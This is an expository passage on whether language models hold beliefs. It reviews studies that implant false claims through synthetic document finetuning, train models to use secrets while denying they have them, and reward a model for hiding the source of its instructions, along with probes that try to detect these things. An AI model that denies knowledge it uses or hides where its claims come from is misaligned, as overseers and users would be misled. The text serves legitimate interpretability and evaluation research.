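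Without the tag and the web pages, the trained model tended to bring up the claim in answers to unrelated questions, which could easily mislead someone looking for beliefs. When the researchers told such models that they had recently learned something false, the models sometimes named the implanted claim. But they named it about as often when told they had learned something true, so they seem to have named it because the topic was prominent rather than because they had judged the claim false.

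The variety of the documents also matters. Models trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the original description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on questions that concerned the claim only indirectly. Direct questions alone would not have shown whether a model had learned to use the claim or only to state it.

### The claims that researchers implanted

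Slocum and colleagues chose 24 claims that differed in how hard they would be to believe.

| Group | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |
| Subtle | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until they are three or four |
| Before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | In August 2022, Kansas voters approved an amendment that removed protections for abortion rights |
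| After the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | In December 2024, the Assad regime in Syria quickly crushed an uprising |

They implanted the claims one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. For comparison, they also tried two other methods. One was to state each claim in the model's instructions, using the most convincing of 20 prompts. The other was to edit the model's weights directly, as other researchers had done to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

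### Whether the models used and defended the claims

The researchers first tested generality, or whether a model used an implanted claim when nobody had mentioned it. One of the egregious claims was that cakes should bake at 450°F, about 100 degrees hotter than usual. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the implanted claim or the truth.

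SDF and prompting did well on these tests, though less well with egregious claims, while direct editing did badly. One SDF model had been given the implanted claim that traders unconsciously favour prices based on the Fibonacci sequence. When asked what to teach finance students, it recommended neuroscience and cited the invented researchers from its training documents. SDF models' answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean also fitted their implanted claims, although the documents were all in English.

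The researchers then told the models that their recent training had included something false, and asked them to answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". They also asked the models to find mistakes in a passage that supported the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. SDF models usually kept the claim unless it was egregious, while prompted models often dropped it. For example, after the warning about false training, the SDF model still said that the Kansas amendment had passed, but the prompted model correctly said that voters had rejected it.

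Longer reasoning made little difference. When Qwen3-32B reasoned about six implanted claims, it switched sides partway through in at most about 10 percent of cases. Stronger evidence had more effect, as SDF models were much less likely to stand by a claim after a web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But a model without SDF training also moved towards a false claim when the search supported it, so giving up a claim after a contrary search result is poor evidence that the model never believed it.

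An SDF model might only be pretending that the claim is true. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told a model without SDF training to pretend, and it did well on direct questions. But when they described situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm, the pretending model was much less likely than SDF models to give the false answer, for subtle claims and for events before the cutoff. In the persona experiment, Qwen3-32B had behaved more like the pretending model.

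Plausibility strongly affected the results. Before implanting each claim, the researchers had the original model choose between the false answer and the true one, and measured how much probability it gave to the false one. That probability accounted for close to 60 percent of the variation between claims on most tests. The model's own plausibility ratings predicted success less well.

### Where probes and behaviour disagreed

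Slocum and colleagues also trained a truth probe on 200 statements about unrelated subjects, then applied it to pairs of statements, one true and one false, about each implanted claim. They counted an implantation as successful only if the probe labelled the false statement true and the true one false. SDF usually passed this test, except with the most egregious claims. Prompting usually passed too, although the prompted models had often given up the same claims when challenged.

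Slocum and colleagues conclude from the challenges that prompted models don't really believe what the prompt tells them. If so, the probe may have detected the answer that the prompt called for, like the probe that Jayabahu trained only on conversations with allies. But the prompt may instead have changed the model's belief until the challenge changed it back. When the researchers applied the probe again after warning the models about false training, its readings fell much further for prompted models than for SDF models. Probes and behaviour thus agreed better when the researchers used both in the same situation. This result fits either explanation, because the warning could have changed the expected answer or the belief.

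The researchers also ran a stricter test, checking for any difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing. They trained probes on all but one of these 60 subjects and tested them on the one left out. The probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all five about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

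A probe that can distinguish implanted claims from true ones doesn't show that the model disbelieves the implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to examine one such probe and found that it relied partly on concepts related to falsehood, but also on concepts related to hypothetical situations and to how normal something is. Words that express surprise were far more common in the synthetic documents than on ordinary web pages. A probe could therefore have identified some implanted claims because the model had learned them as surprising, which is compatible with believing them.

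A model's behaviour on one task could also conflict with its behaviour on another. The model that had learned the false inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find mistakes in a text that stated it. Saying that the model believes or disbelieves this law would therefore describe it poorly. It is better to say which law the model treats as true in each task.

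### One model for any claim

SDF requires a new round of training for every claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe whatever claim appears in a certain place in its instructions. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, putting the relevant claim before each document, and then tested it on new claims.

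A response counted as a success only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the instructions as its source. On simple questions, the original model did this 9 percent of the time. Training on 100 claims raised this to 65 percent, and training on 10,000 to 86 percent. When users insisted that the model was wrong, the trained model gave up the claim more often than models that had learned the same claim through SDF.

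The rule about mentioning the source helps to separate believing a claim from believing only that the instructions contain it. A model that writes "the provided facts say that New York is the capital of Canada" may have only the second belief. But people also cite sources they believe, as when someone says they read in the newspaper that a bridge has closed. The measure could therefore miss some beliefs, perhaps including those about events after the knowledge cutoff, for which the model often cited its instructions because it had no other information.

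Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the claim without citing its instructions. They warn that this could just teach the model not to mention the instructions. So they used a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared while the model answered. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false claim, but in the trained models they were no more prominent for false claims than for true ones.

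This result is useful evidence because the researchers hadn't trained the model to produce it. It suggests that the model wasn't silently rejecting the claim, but a model can also show no sign of doubt because it never considers whether the claim is true. For claims about the model's own situation, such as whether it is being tested, Sutradhar and Roger measured only its behaviour, so they don't say that it believes them.

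### Facts that a model uses but denies knowing

In the SDF experiments, models stated their implanted claims freely. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to use a piece of information and deny having it. One model gave hints about a secret word, one followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, and one gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender. All three used the information about as well as models given it openly in their prompts, which is good evidence that they had it.

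A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret. It received either text that the model with the secret had produced under various methods of questioning, or readings from that model's activations. The table gives the results when the auditor had to rely on questions about the secret itself.

| Secret | Best questioning methods | Internal methods |
|---|---|---|
| The user's gender | Over 90 percent | Better than the model's ordinary replies alone, but below the best questioning |
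| The encoded instruction | Over 90 percent | Better than the model's ordinary replies alone, but below the best questioning |
| The secret word | Mostly ineffective | Mostly ineffective |

These percentages don't all measure the same thing. The auditor had a 50 percent chance of guessing the gender correctly. It had five guesses at the encoded instruction, and the score measured how close the best guess came in meaning. Questioning did badly on the secret word partly because training had strongly suppressed that English word.

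More generally, internal methods did worse because a model that refuses to answer a question about its secret may not need to use the secret while refusing, so its activations may not contain it. When the model answered ordinary questions that required the secret, readings from its activations generally helped the auditor. The same readings from an untrained model didn't help, except slightly with the encoded instruction, which an untrained model could partly decode. Activations can reveal a standing belief only when the model is using it, so researchers still need to choose a task that requires the belief before they read the activations.

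One method also sometimes gave ambiguous readings for the model that knew the user's gender, producing words associated with both men and women. The activations could contain both concepts because the model was contrasting them, as a person does when thinking "she's a woman, not a man."

### Near neighbours of the intended belief

Even when an implanted belief passes all these tests, it may not be exactly the one researchers intended. Slocum and colleagues describe the claim about cakes in several ways: that professional bakers recommend 450°F, that people commonly bake cakes at 450°F, and that cakes are best baked at 450°F. A model could believe any one without the others. In one example, Qwen3-32B acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but decided that 450°F was better. It seems to have believed that 450°F is the best temperature, but not that it is the usual one.

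The judges in this study couldn't detect such differences reliably, because they only decided whether an answer fitted the implanted account, fitted the true account, or didn't clearly fit either. Code that sets a smart oven to 450°F fits all three versions of the claim. We could tell these versions apart by asking what temperature most cookbooks give, what professionals use, and which of two cakes would turn out better.

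In the Kansas example, the researchers intended to replace a belief but may have added a second one instead. The real amendment, which voters rejected, was called "Value Them Both", while the synthetic documents called it "Value the Unborn". An SDF model might believe that "Value the Unborn" passed and still believe that "Value Them Both" failed, much as Anna has different beliefs about the morning star and the evening star. Asking about the vote without naming the amendment may elicit whichever belief is stronger. Asking about each name separately, and then whether they refer to the same amendment, would show whether the new belief had replaced the old one.

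A model can also learn something broader than the intended claim. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things were real or fictional, including Hogwarts and invented places such as the Ondari River. Models trained by SDF on a single claim had largely lost the ability to tell real things from invented ones, while the model trained on many claims mostly kept it. If a model has become more willing to accept anything as real, its acceptance of the implanted claim is weaker evidence that it believes that claim in particular.

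In the gender experiment, the same training examples could have taught the model that the user is a woman, that all its users are women, or that it should write as though they were. The auditor only had to choose between "male" and "female", so even a perfect score would not have shown which of these the model had learned. We could tell the model that a man had just taken over the keyboard. If it believed it was advising a woman, it should change its advice, but if it had only learned a style of answering, it might not.

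### Full internal access and the difference between belief and acceptance

Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein acknowledge that we have much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but add that "we have perfect internal access to LLMs" (quoted by Friedman and Duede). Researchers can record every activation in a model whose weights they hold, which nobody can do with the signals in a human brain. This access should make it easier for a representationalist to find the states that count as beliefs.

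Friedman and Duede reply that probes can't distinguish believing a claim from merely accepting it. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, they take accepting a claim to mean treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. An engineer might believe that last night's backup worked but plan a risky upgrade as though it had failed. Beliefs respond to evidence and otherwise stay much the same across situations, whereas what we accept can also depend on what is at stake.

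A state of acceptance could do well on the four standards for a belief-like state. It can guide what a model writes, concern many subjects and be fairly consistent with the model's other states. A probe trained on true and false statements might respond to acceptance just as it does to belief. Friedman and Duede conclude that we have to see how the model behaves across many situations in which both the evidence and the practical stakes vary.

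Varying the stakes is harder to interpret than this suggests, because the stakes also affect what someone with an uncertain belief should do. By the same break-even calculation as for bets, an engineer who is 95 percent sure that the backup worked should go ahead if a failed backup would be ten times as bad as a delay, but wait if it would be 100 times as bad, even though her belief is the same in both cases.

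We could test whether she merely accepts that the backup failed by looking for choices that no single credence explains. For example, she might bet a colleague that the backup worked but, at the same odds, plan the upgrade as though it hadn't. Smolin and Wilder's method could be adapted to look for this pattern in models, because it tests whether one hidden number predicts many kinds of decision.

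Slocum and colleagues' test with harmful consequences partly separates belief from pretence. Models that had learned subtle claims through SDF kept acting on them when a mistake would cause harm, as we would expect if they believed them, while the model that was only pretending mostly stopped. The result is not conclusive, since the models may not have taken the described harm seriously. But the standard probe had not separated prompted claims from SDF claims at all, so on this point the evidence favours Friedman and Duede.

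Internal evidence can still be useful. Researchers can apply a probe in many situations too, as Slocum and colleagues did when they warned models about false training. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded a model for hiding its source, which made its behaviour harder to trust, but their readings of its internals helped to rule out silent disbelief. Goldstein and Levinstein's "perfect access" is only access to a model's internal numbers. We still need to know what those numbers do in different situations before we can say which belief, if any, they carry.

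Friedman and Duede raise another possibility, that a model's beliefs are fragmented, so that different situations bring out different ones. The model that used the false law of gravity in calculations but rejected it in a text may be an example. If so, probing it during only one of those tasks would miss the belief that the other brings out.

### Patterns that no single state encodes

Internal methods also have difficulty when a system behaves as though it has a belief but no single internal state corresponds to it. Smith and colleagues give the example of an enormous table that stores a suitable reply to every question. Some replies might look like lies, but those entries needn't share anything that a probe could learn to recognise. Nothing in the table would help us predict which other replies were false.

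They also describe a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack. An opponent can use this pattern to predict the program's moves. But the program may have no state that represents discovered attacks, because it finds each move separately by searching through possible continuations. The case resembles Dennett's program that "thinks it should get its queen out early".

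Smith and colleagues don't think language models work quite this way, but something similar could happen with an implanted claim. Different documents might teach a model to write 450°F in recipes, set ovens to 450°F in code and budget for hotter bakeries, without giving it any shared state that represents the temperature at which cakes bake. The model's success on new kinds of question makes this less likely, but doesn't rule it out. Researchers could test for a shared state by finding a part of the activations that controls the temperature in recipes and changing it. If the oven code and budgets changed to match, all three probably depend on shared information.

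If they didn't change, an interpretationist could still say that the model believes cakes bake at 450°F, provided this predicts what the model does. A representationalist would have to deny it or look for several more specific states, such as one about recipes and another about oven settings. So failing to find a single state would count against the belief only on some accounts of belief.

### What each method can separate

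The methods make different mistakes, so agreement between two of them is most useful when they are unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

| Method | What it can separate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | Contents that imply different answers, such as "six today" and "six every day" | Treating a view that the question created as one the model already had |
| Challenges to an answer | Claims a model defends and claims it readily drops | Mistaking politeness or new evidence for earlier disbelief |
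| Written reasoning | Different facts that could have led to the same answer | Assuming that a model didn't use what it left out |
| Decisions | Contents that call for different choices, and degrees of belief | Mistaking a goal or a habit for a belief |
| Changes of role or setting | What the model believes and what its character believes | Mistaking a real change of belief for pretence, or the reverse |
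| Truth probes | Supplied sentences that the model treats as true and ones it treats as false | Detecting something that usually accompanies truth, such as the expected answer |
| Descriptions of activations | Concepts that the researcher hadn't thought to look for | Attributing the describer's own details to the model |
| Interventions on activations | Information the model uses and information that is merely present | Changing only the words of an answer and concluding that the belief has changed |
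| Implanted claims | The intended claim and the one it should replace | Counting a near neighbour as the intended belief |
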